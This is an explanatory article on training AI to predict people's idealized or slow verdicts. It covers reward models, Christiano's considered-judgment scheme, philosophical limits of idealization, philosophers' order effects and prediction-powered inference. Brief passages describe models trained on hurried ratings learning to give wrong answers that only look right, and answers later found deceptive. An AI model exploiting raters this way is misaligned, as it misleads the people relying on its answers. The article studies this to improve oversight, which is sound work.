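# Predicting idealized human verdicts from judgments made with more and less deliberation

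## What is being predicted, and why anyone would want to

Predicting idealized human verdicts is an approach to training artificial intelligence (AI) in which a model learns to forecast what a person would conclude about a case after much more thought than they have given it. Developers collect judgments of the same cases at several *deliberation budgets*, which are limits on the time, information and help a person may use before answering. A *fast judgment* is made on a small budget and a *slow judgment* on a large one. The model uses the way judgments change between budgets to predict the verdict at a *target budget*, which might be a week of research. The most ambitious versions aim to predict the *idealized verdict*, which is what the person would conclude after unlimited, or ideally good, reflection. The approach belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what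 people actually want. The approach is mostly a proposal, though one research project tested a modest version in 2017 and 2018.

### Training on human ratings

Interest in slow judgments comes from how developers train language models. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then ask people to rate the model's answers, typically by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. They use many such ratings to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score estimating how much a rater would like it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

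A reward model already predicts the judgments that human raters give under their working conditions, usually in minutes rather than days. This works well enough when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one in a few minutes. But a rater who cannot follow a proof, or has no time to look up the citations, has to rely on surface features such as fluent prose and a confident tone. The reward model then scores those features, and training pushes the language model towards answers that look right to a hurried reader, including wrong answers whose faults that reader would miss.

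In his 2017 workshop slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans described the danger of optimizing for signals that are easy to obtain, such as quick human judgments, advertising revenue and stock prices. These signals correlate with slow judgments, so a system that optimizes for them may do well at first, but Evans expected the two to diverge eventually.

Collecting only slow judgments would remove this problem, but few developers could afford it. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, its page on the same research, Ought estimated that a single slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. Evans wanted training on slow judgments to be competitive with training on cheap signals, with a training set of similar size, similar speed in use, and a training time that is not twenty times longer. Prediction is appealing because a developer can collect a few slow judgments and infer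 the rest.

### A current shortage of careful judgment

A large example comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it has not released. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, the International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Experts typically need months or years to accept a major result. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) argue that the limited supply of human attention cannot keep up with this volume of work.

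Outsiders have not yet checked much of the work. According to OpenAI's own notes to the collection, summarized in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), roughly 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen papers and credited an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, so outsiders may have contributed little to these corrections.

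The most systematic outside result comes from Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). An automated checker found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. Eleven preprints are a small sample, and Liu counts the checker among "our systems". OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified one number theorist's work, but in late November he told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof (relayed by 72news.ru in *FT*, 2026). There seems to be no public count of how many of the 722 manuscripts an outside expert has read in full.

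Fast judgments, by contrast, are plentiful. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports several. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, with some possibly serious errors. Both may be right, since Bauerschmidt was reacting to the writing and Sutherland was forecasting what careful readers will find in the proofs. A reward model trained on reactions to the writing would give higher scores to tidier papers, whether or not their theorems were true.

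Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a machine can do part of the checking. When Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any person could check. The organization that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Someone still has to judge whether a formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes an OpenAI manuscript that requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape assembled from triangles), a requirement its Lean version omits. Medical advice and choices between public policies have no equivalent of Lean, and a careful person's verdict is often the best standard available.

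### The notation, and one row of numbers

Evans introduced the prediction problem with a claim that Mitt Romney made in 2012, that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government and had not merely slowed its growth. Alice, an imaginary judge, states how probable she thinks it is that the claim is true, and revises her answer as she gets more time. Evans wrote h(x; t) for Alice's answer about case x after time t, and h\*(x) for her answer after long deliberation and research, for instance five days. With more than one judge it helps to name the person too:

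h(x, u, t) = the judgment of case x by person u after budget t.

Evans gave Alice four claims to judge. The numbers illustrate the problem and do not come from an experiment.

| Claim | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | Careful verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
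| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So h(Romney, Alice, 20 s) is 50 percent. Alice grows more doubtful over the first five minutes, becomes slightly less doubtful by the ninth, and rejects the claim outright after days of work. Her fast judgments point in the right direction, but a forecaster who assumed at nine minutes that she had finished changing her mind would have been 25 points off. The claim about Keynesian economics is harder to predict. Alice's answer doesn't change at all over nine minutes of thought, yet her careful verdict is 20 percent, so a model that had only her answers to that claim would have no sign of the change. It would need other evidence, perhaps the wording of the claim or how her views moved on similar ones.

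Other people's answers can also help. Evans added a second judge, Bob, who gives the Romney claim 55 percent after 20 seconds and 70 percent at every later point. The model may use Bob's answers as evidence, but its target is still h\*(x) for Alice, which may differ from Bob's careful verdict.

The target also differs from the truth about Massachusetts. Evans gave two reasons for predicting a person's verdict instead of the fact. First, the slow judgments he ultimately wanted to predict depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false. Second, even for political claims, the labels researchers can get are expert judgments, and some of those are wrong. However, if Alice would still be mistaken after five days, a perfect predictor of her five-day verdict would reproduce her mistake.

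### Observed and unobserved targets

The difficulty of the prediction depends mainly on whether anyone has collected judgments at the target budget, T. Suppose T is five days and Alice has spent five days on each of thirty claims. The developer then has thirty values of h(x, Alice, T), and can train a model on twenty of them and test it on the other ten. Predicting her five-day verdict on a new claim is an ordinary statistical problem. Thirty labels may be too few, or the new claim may be unlike the old ones, but the developer can measure the error and reduce it by paying for more labels.

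Suppose that T is a year, and that nobody has deliberated on any claim for longer than five days. Five days is the *longest observed budget*, and the developer has no value of h(x, u, T) for any case or person. Recruiting a thousand more judges for five days each would give more detail about how people think over five days, but no examples of what they think after a year. Predicting a verdict at a budget beyond the longest observed one is *extrapolation*, while predicting within the observed range is interpolation. Extrapolation needs an assumption about how judgments change with further thought, for example that the changes keep shrinking, or that whatever happened between an hour and a day will happen again between a day and a year. The developer cannot test this assumption beyond five days, because there are no data for those budgets.

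Without the last column, Alice's sequence of judgments on Romney (50, 40, 20, 25) is equally compatible with a final verdict of 0, with her staying at 25, and with a recovery to 60 once she finds a budget document that supports him. Even a long run of steady answers may mislead. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in which twelve independent rounds of checking by leading AI models found no error. A further check, by the same program that examined the OpenAI preprints, found one. A human referee who had read the draft twelve times without finding an error would have had similar grounds for thinking the proof correct.

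A target is observed if someone has collected judgments at its budget, however long that budget is. Journals, for example, have plenty of verdicts on record that took six months of refereeing. A one-day verdict is unobserved if every rater stopped after an hour. A developer who can afford even a few year-long judgments can turn the one-year verdict into an observed target and go back to measuring errors. This is impossible for unlimited reflection, because nobody can collect an example of it. The most a developer can aim at is the *limit verdict*, the value on which h(x, u, t) settles as t grows without bound, if it settles.

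### Where the idea came from

In February 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a blog post on training a system with many judgments that are easy to obtain and few that are hard to obtain. One of several applications he listed was predicting the answers people give after increasingly long reflection.

Ought, a research organization, and the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford ran an experiment on predicting people's deliberative judgments. Evans, who worked at the institute, presented early results at a machine-learning conference in a workshop talk listed as *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017). Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues published the full account, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, in July 2018. Participants judged politicians' statements and estimation puzzles under several time limits,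 and the fast judgments provided some information about the careful answers.

Ought saw the work as a simplified test for a larger plan, in which fast systems learn to predict the judgments of people who receive more and more help. The project predicted only careful answers that already existed, so the researchers could score every prediction. In the subtitle of their slides *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) joked about spending a million dollars cleverly and getting no conference paper out of it. The project did not start the line of follow-up papers its backers might have hoped for.

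In a later comment on an online forum, one writer proposed going beyond the observed range. Under this proposal, called "extrapolated reward", a model rewards itself only for what it predicts people would reward if they had infinite time to consider their decisions. Training would begin with ordinary ratings. People would then review the answers more carefully, and might discover that an answer they had liked was deceptive. This second pass could cover all the answers, some of them, or a different set. Each further pass would use more resources and more reflection than the last. In use, the model would predict the limit of the rewards people would give and act on that prediction.

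This is only an informal sketch. Unlike in the two earlier efforts, its target is the limit itself, which nobody can observe. The writer assumes that the rewards approach a limit and doesn't explain how a model could learn that limit from three or four passes.

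## Choosing the verdict to predict, and whether unlimited reflection has one

A developer has to choose which verdict the model should predict before anyone can say what counts as a wrong prediction. The simplest choice is a particular person's verdict after a set amount of deliberation, such as Evans's five days. The developer must also specify which sources the person may consult and what help they may get. The target is then clear, and anyone who doubts a prediction can pay that person to deliberate under those conditions and compare the verdict with the prediction.

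Five days is an arbitrary limit, since Alice might find her mistake on the sixth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) described the same problem for much longer reflection in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagined defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies approving each step, and saw no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years. But Carlsmith was looking for a definition of value, and he noted that the problem doesn't affect someone who only wants a process better than their present judgment. A developer trying to improve on two-minute ratings is in that position.

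### Considered judgment

Paul Christiano's proposal gets more out of a budget of a few days. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines receiving a question Q and working on it for a few days with the usual tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and one unusual tool, an oracle that instantly answers any other question. The oracle's answer to a question Q′ is whatever Christiano would have concluded if he had started from Q′, with the same few days and the same oracle. Write J for the oracle and R(Q; J) for his answer to Q when he can consult J. Then J is his *considered judgment* if

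J(Q) = R(Q; J) for every question Q,

so that a few more days of thought with J's help would leave all of J's answers as they are.

Under this definition, an ordinary player's considered judgment about chess could be perfect, even though nobody in the process thinks for more than a few days. To decide whether White wins from a position, Christiano asks J about every position one move later. Those answers depend on positions two moves later, and so on until checkmate, where anyone can see who has won.

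At least one such J exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a continuous map must leave some point unmoved. The theorem applies because Christiano limits questions and answers to computer files of at most one gigabyte, which makes their number finite, and allows J to answer at random. The randomness is necessary because a person might always answer the opposite of what the oracle predicts. No fixed yes-or-no answer from J is consistent for that person, but answering yes half the time is.

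The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one J. Chess positions can repeat, and if a player overlooks this, the answers may form a loop in which each depends on the next, so any single value for the whole loop is consistent. Christiano also considers a "virus", an answer that makes anyone who reads it give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. An oracle that answered every question with the virus would satisfy the equation too. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely and expects people to catch such failures by checking their reasoning in great detail. If they could not, he would favour questions whose chains of sub-questions always end.

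Christiano also worries that the thinker may not be capable enough to start with. A four-year-old with this oracle would still give poor answers about political economy, because they wouldn't know to ask how to approach the question. He thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days to think are capable enough.

The main advantage of Christiano's scheme for prediction is that people can produce the training data. Each label is an answer that somebody reached in a few days while consulting the current version of the model, so nobody has to think for a thousand years. The model answers 99 percent of questions alone, and a person works through a training question the other 1 percent of the time. The choice of training questions matters because nearly all randomly generated questions are gibberish, and a model could be right about 99.999 percent of them but wrong about every question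 anyone cares about. Christiano therefore trains the model on the kinds of questions that come up while people answer other questions.

### What a limit verdict requires

The limit verdict has no arbitrary stopping point, and it extends the familiar experience of a desire changing when we learn more. Loeb (1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged, and stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defense attorney and not the accused. If learning one fact improves a desire, learning every relevant fact should improve it as far as possible. Philosophers have built theories of well-being on this idea. In Peter Railton's version, which Loeb quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances".

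To state what the limit needs, the notation has to include the course that reflection takes. Write σ for a course of reflection, meaning which considerations a person meets and in what order, and h(x, u, t; σ) for the judgment she has reached by time t along that course. A single limit verdict exists if two conditions hold:

1. Along every course σ, judgments settle. There is a value L(σ) such that, for any margin of error, the judgment eventually comes within that margin of L(σ) and stays there.
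2. L(σ) is the same for every course σ.

A person's judgment can change more and more slowly without ever settling. Suppose that Alice's probability for some claim after t days is 50 + 40 sin(ln t) percent. From day 100 onwards, it never moves by more than half a point in a day, and the most it can move in a day keeps shrinking towards zero. Yet she is at 90 percent after about five days, at 10 percent after 111 days, and back at 90 percent after seven years. These swings continue forever, so she has no limit verdict.

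An ideal statistical reasoner would meet both conditions. If Alice's probabilities are coherent and she revises them only by conditioning on facts as she learns them, she can be certain that her probability for any claim will settle, and she will reach the same value from the same facts, whatever order she learns them in. But these results don't cover thinking through an argument whose premises Alice already knew, or changing what she cares about, and slow judgments involve plenty of both.

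The second condition fails in a simple example. Alice is undecided about whether the law should let people sell a kidney, and has two essays to read. *Liberty* argues that the law should respect any bargain between consenting adults that harms nobody else. *Poverty* argues that consent given out of desperation doesn't count. Alice reads carefully, but once she has accepted a principle, she rejects later arguments that conflict with it. If she starts with *Liberty*, then *Poverty* looks to her like an excuse for overruling poor people's decisions. If she starts with *Poverty*, then *Liberty* seems irrelevant, because most sellers would be desperate. Whether she ends up supporting legal sales therefore depends on which essay she reads first.

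| Order of reading | At the start | After one essay | After both | After rereading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liberty*, then *Poverty* | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| *Poverty*, then *Liberty* | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Alice's final verdict depends on which essay she reads first, even though she reads the same material and settles on a view in both cases. The average of the two outcomes is 50 percent, which is not the view she ends up with in either case. A third essay might lead her to the same verdict in both cases, but nothing guarantees it.

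### Why the conditions may fail

Carlsmith suspects that real reflection is like this. He was examining a view he had tentatively held, that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. Two versions of him might eventually read every book and have every experience, but still value different things because they did so in a different order. Ordinary lives are certainly contingent in this way. In his example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, and ends up reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

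Carlsmith also argues that a person's approval of their own reflection doesn't show that it went well. In his example, a novel free of falsehoods and logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and the question is whether his ideal reflection should include reading it. After reading it he would think so, but a victim of brainwashing might also approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith considers this kind of "self-ratification" too easy to achieve. A verdict that has stopped changing may therefore come from a bad process that leads people to approve of it.

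"Reflection" can also refer to more than one procedure. People who weigh general principles against their intuitions about cases have to decide how much a theory's simplicity should count, and more information about the world doesn't settle that. A developer could let each person choose a procedure, but many people would be torn about that choice as well. Asking which procedure they would choose if they were idealized is circular, because idealizing them already requires a procedure. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on the matter using the best rule.

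Other critics question whether a fully informed self would have any authority over the actual one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that basing a person's good on fully informed preferences is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he held that the limitations these theories remove are basic to how people come to value things. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, described the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view from which a person would know all at once what living each of her possible lives would be like. A being that could hold all this in mind would differ greatly from the actual person, and it is unclear why she should defer to it.

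Carlsmith illustrates the same worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something the present Joe cannot understand. The best explanation galaxy Joe can offer is that it is a little like happiness. Even if every course of reflection settled on the same value, so that the limit verdict existed and was unique, that verdict might still be a trap. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it captures every version of him on the way to full information.

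### Replies, and Yudkowsky's rule for acting on agreement

Sobel himself later defended part of the program. The philosopher David Enoch had argued that improving a procedure makes sense only if there is an independent fact for it to track. For example, people check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel replied that idealization has another purpose, to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like. Someone carefully testing which ice cream a person likes best would have them clean their palate between flavors and would vary the order, so that the lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't determine the result. These precautions make sense even if the best flavor is simply the one the taster prefers.

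This is a good answer to Enoch, but it doesn't help much with Alice. The taste of toothpaste fades, so the same person can try the flavors again in another order, but Alice can't go back to how she was before she read *Liberty*.

Carlsmith offers two replies to his own objections. The first is to hope that most courses of reflection converge. This hope seems more reasonable for Romney's claim about the Massachusetts government, where budget documents constrain every careful judge, than for judgments about the sale of kidneys. The second is to tolerate some disagreement. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so their shared verdict against it can guide him even if they disagree about much else. A commenter on the essay suggested moving in small steps, with each step approved at the one before it, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable. The commenter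 admitted that even the early steps would involve value judgments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, built a proposal around partial agreement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where those extrapolated wishes agree. He used three quantities to describe how far to trust an extrapolation.

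*Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Alice's view on kidney sales has a wide spread because she may end up at 90 percent or at 10 percent. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the verdict would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, as Carlsmith finds galaxy Joe's machines.

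In this scheme, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also set a higher standard for acting than for refraining. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

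This answers the objection from order by giving up the claim that every question has a single verdict. The AI then has little to act on in contested cases, where people might most want guidance. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example of likely agreement, that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to become paperclips, but this leaves a great deal undecided. People may also agree less at the end of reflection than at the start. In a forum discussion titled *CEV*, one commenter argued that coherence gets harder the further wishes are extrapolated, and proposed combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. Whether more thought increases or reduces agreement is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject.

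When different courses of reflection would reach different verdicts, a model could also predict the distribution of those verdicts. The developer specifies a set of courses and how likely each one is, and the model predicts what share of them end at each verdict. For Alice, the correct prediction is half at 90 percent and half at 10 percent. The courses don't have to agree for this target to be defined, and if the developer also fixes the budget at five days, they don't have to settle either.

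A person can come to the arguments fresh only once, so nobody can observe the whole distribution of one person's verdicts across different orders of the arguments. Researchers can instead randomly assign different orders to different people and compare the groups.

### Order effects among philosophers

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran experiments of this kind on philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), they found that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tested whether reflection would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

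The participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two in random order and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

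The researchers again chose half the participants at random and asked them to reflect on arguments for and against their initial position, and on how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after each case before they saw the question, and could then take as long as they liked to answer.

The order of the cases clearly affected judgments. Switch received an average rating of 3.2 from participants who saw it first and 4.2 from those who saw it second, which are on opposite sides of neutral. Only 24 percent rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when it came second. The instructions to reflect also affected judgments, with 39 percent of the reflecting group rating their two cases equally, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the researchers found no sign that reflection or philosophical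 training reduced the order effect, although the study was large enough that it would very likely have detected even a small reduction in the effect on ratings. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent gave equal ratings in one order and 56 percent in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Wording also had a large effect. Participants chose between a safe program and a gamble in response to various disasters. For example, if a disease was expected to kill 800 people, the safe program would save 200 and the gamble had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32 percent took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79 percent took it when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would die. Defining a course of reflection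 therefore requires specifying how the case is worded, as well as the order in which arguments arrive.

These results are weak evidence about unlimited reflection, because the reflection was short. The median participant in the reflecting group spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case and 66 on the second, about twice as long as the others. The experiment shows that another minute of thought doesn't remove order effects, but five days might. The philosophers' earlier thinking is more informative, since 40 percent of them reported already having a stable opinion about the trolley problem, and the order effect was no smaller among those philosophers. But they also answered within a minute or two, without a chance to go back and compare their answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their result surprising and were still inclined to believe that enough expertise would help.

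The evidence about general principles is less discouraging. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Support was 62 percent in one order and 46 percent in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, which was not a significant difference. Later work has confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgments of cases, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. If principles are steadier than reactions to cases, people who reason from them for long enough might return to the same verdict.

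### What each target demands of the later steps

The choice of target determines which judgments the developer has to buy and what the developer has to take on trust.

| Target | Judgments to collect | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at a named budget | Many fast judgments, with some at the named budget if affordable | New cases resemble the labeled ones; if nobody has judged at the named budget, also a rule for how judgments change beyond the longest observed one |
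| Considered judgment | Answers from people who spent a few days consulting the current model | Training arrives at a good fixed point, and people notice bad answers from the model |
| Limit verdict | Judgments of the same cases at several budgets, and in several orders | Judgments settle, they settle on one value, and the observed changes indicate which value |
| Distribution of verdicts | Judgments from many people in randomly assigned orders | The chosen courses of reflection are the right ones, and differences between people can stand in for one person's possible courses |

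A developer who chooses to predict the limit verdict will probably fit a curve to the judgments and use the value it approaches, but judgments made over a few days may give no evidence of the limit even if it exists. For considered judgment, the best labels can't be collected until there is a working model, so the developer has to alternate between collecting labels and training. A developer who chooses a distribution has to decide what to do when the verdicts disagree. If half of Alice's possible courses of reflection end in favor of kidney sales and half against, a reward model that uses the average will treat her as having no strong view either way. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the system would leave the question open.

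## Training on many cheap judgments and few expensive ones

Suppose a developer wants a system to predict Alice's verdict after five hours of research, but can collect that verdict for only one case in a hundred. Christiano's 2016 blog post describes the general problem, in which each case x has possible labels z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and the system is supposed to predict zₙ. For Alice, z₁ could be her answer after a minute, z₂ her answer after twenty minutes and z₃ her five-hour verdict. The developer collects z₁ for every case, z₂ for a random sample of cases, and z₃ for a random sample of those.

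### Christiano's algorithm

The basic version trains a predictor at each level to predict the next level up. With three labels, it can work as follows:

1. On the few cases with all three labels, train a predictor f₂, which sees the case, z₁ and z₂, to predict z₃.
2. On the larger set of cases with z₁ and z₂, train f₁, which sees only the case and z₁, to predict what f₂ would say.
3. On every case, train f₀, which sees only the case, to predict what f₁ would say.

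The developer then uses f₀, which needs no human judgment. It has learned from every case, although only one in a hundred had a five-hour verdict. But errors pass down the chain. If f₂ rates well-written answers too highly, f₁ and f₀ will learn to do the same, and more one-minute judgments will only make them reproduce the error more precisely.

Christiano's improved version adds a correction. Take just two labels, and let ε be the probability that the developer collects the expensive one, z₂, for a given case. Let f be the forecast of z₂ based on the case and z₁. The final predictor then trains on

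f + (z₂ − f)/ε if the developer collected z₂, and on f alone if not.

Suppose that f is 0.6, the careful verdict would be 1, and ε is 1 percent. In the 99 percent of such cases that nobody checks, the training target is 0.6, which is too low by 0.4. In the 1 percent that are checked, the target is 0.6 + 0.4/0.01 = 40.6. This makes no sense as a verdict, but it makes the average target correct (0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 40.6 = 1). Dividing by ε multiplies the correction in each checked case by a hundred, which makes up for the roughly 99 similar cases that got no correction. The average is correct even when f is inaccurate, but a less accurate f makes the corrections larger and the training noisier.

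When judgments come from more than two levels of deliberation, the developer makes a correction at each step and divides it by the probability that a case reaches that step. If one case in ten gets a twenty-minute judgment and one in ten of those gets a five-hour verdict, the developer divides the first correction by 0.1 and the second by 0.01.

### What the cheap scores are worth

The same correction has a separate life in statistics. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, used it to estimate averages and other quantities from a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. They trace the version for averages to survey sampling, where it is called the difference estimator. For N cases with predictions f and n cases that also have a trusted verdict Y, the estimate is

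(average of f over the N cases) − (average of f − Y over the n cases).

Suppose that predictions based on fast judgments average 0.62 over 10,000 cases. On 100 other cases with careful verdicts, the predictions average 0.64 and the verdicts average 0.55. The predictions average 0.09 too high on those 100 cases, so the corrected estimate of the average careful verdict over the 10,000 cases is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53.

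How much this helps depends on how closely the predictions track the verdicts. Suppose about half the verdicts are yes and the rest are no, so their variance is 0.25. With 100 verdicts alone, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is √(0.25/100) = 0.050. Adding predictions for 10,000 cases, including the 100 with verdicts, multiplies the variance of the estimated average by 1 − 0.99ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and verdicts and 0.99 is the share of cases without a verdict. This follows from a variance formula in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), provided the developer weights the predictions to minimize that variance.

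| Correlation with the verdicts | Standard error | Verdicts that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 0.040 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 0.030 | 273 |
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 939 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 cheap scores are worth 173 extra verdicts, which raises the effective total from 100 to 273. At 0.3, they are worth only about ten. Collecting more cheap scores would add little, since even an unlimited supply at 0.8 would raise the total only to 278. A developer at this point gains more from better predictions or more verdicts.

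The weight given to the scores also matters. If scores with a correlation of 0.3 vary as much as the verdicts do, giving them full weight raises the standard error to 0.059, which is worse than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a method that chooses the weight from the data and is "essentially never worse" than using the verdicts alone. The method is less reliable when verdicts are very scarce, because the best weight is then hard to estimate. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is about 0.10 with 100 verdicts but 0.35 with ten, so with ten verdicts a predictor with a correlation of 0.3 would make the estimate worse.

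Another mistake is to train the predictor on the same verdicts that are used to correct it. A predictor fits the cases it was trained on unusually well, so its errors on them look too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this without permanently setting aside any verdicts. With 100 verdicts, a developer could train five predictors, each on 80 of them, and measure each one's errors on the 20 it hasn't seen. They found this consistently more precise than splitting the verdicts once into a training set and a correction set. For developers who do split them once, *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) chooses the proportions by fitting a curve to how fast prediction errors shrink with more training labels. It found on a set of reviews that using a split that was only roughly right reduced precision only slightly.

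These results are about averages, but a reward model has to score individual answers. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the average verdict is known to within about 0.06 (at 95 percent confidence), but the typical error on a single case is 0.3. The correction can still help with training, because training minimizes the average error over all cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their guarantees for simple models trained this way, such as linear and logistic regression, but the proofs don't extend to training a large neural network.

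### Do intermediate labels always help?

Christiano claimed that intermediate labels can only help, and an example shows why this is plausible. Suppose we add twenty-minute judgments to the 10,000 one-minute judgments, which have a correlation of 0.8 with the verdicts, and the 100 five-hour verdicts. The new judgments cover 1,000 of the cases, including all 100 that have verdicts. If predictions using both kinds of judgment have a correlation of 0.9 with the verdicts, the heavily weighted final correction has less to correct, and the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.023. Matching that with verdicts alone would take 469 of them.

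However, the claim assumes that the predictors can learn to ignore a label that carries no information. With few examples, a predictor may instead fit chance patterns in it. The claim also assumes that the developer chooses at random which cases get further labels, or at least knows the probabilities. And it ignores how long the judgments take. Without the twenty-minute judgments, the developer could reach the same standard error by collecting about 74 more five-hour verdicts. The 1,000 intermediate judgments therefore save time only if each takes Alice less than about 22 minutes, or 7 percent of the time a verdict takes, so at twenty minutes each they save only a little.

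### When nobody collects the expensive label

Everything so far requires ε to be above zero. As ε shrinks, the estimate stays right on average but becomes very noisy. If one case in ten thousand gets a verdict on average, a developer with 10,000 cases expects a single verdict, and the standard error in the example is about 0.3. An estimate that noisy is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1, but more verdicts would improve it at a known rate.

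The method fails at ε = 0. In the earlier example, where the target is a one-year verdict and the longest observed budget is five days, the correction would require dividing by zero, and there is no year-long verdict from which to subtract the forecast. The developer's data would be the same whether a year of thought lowered every forecast by 20 points or raised every forecast by 20 points. The algorithm can still produce a number for the year-long verdict, but only by assuming the last correction is zero or by copying the correction from a shorter budget. The guarantee therefore covers only budgets at which someone sometimes collects judgments.

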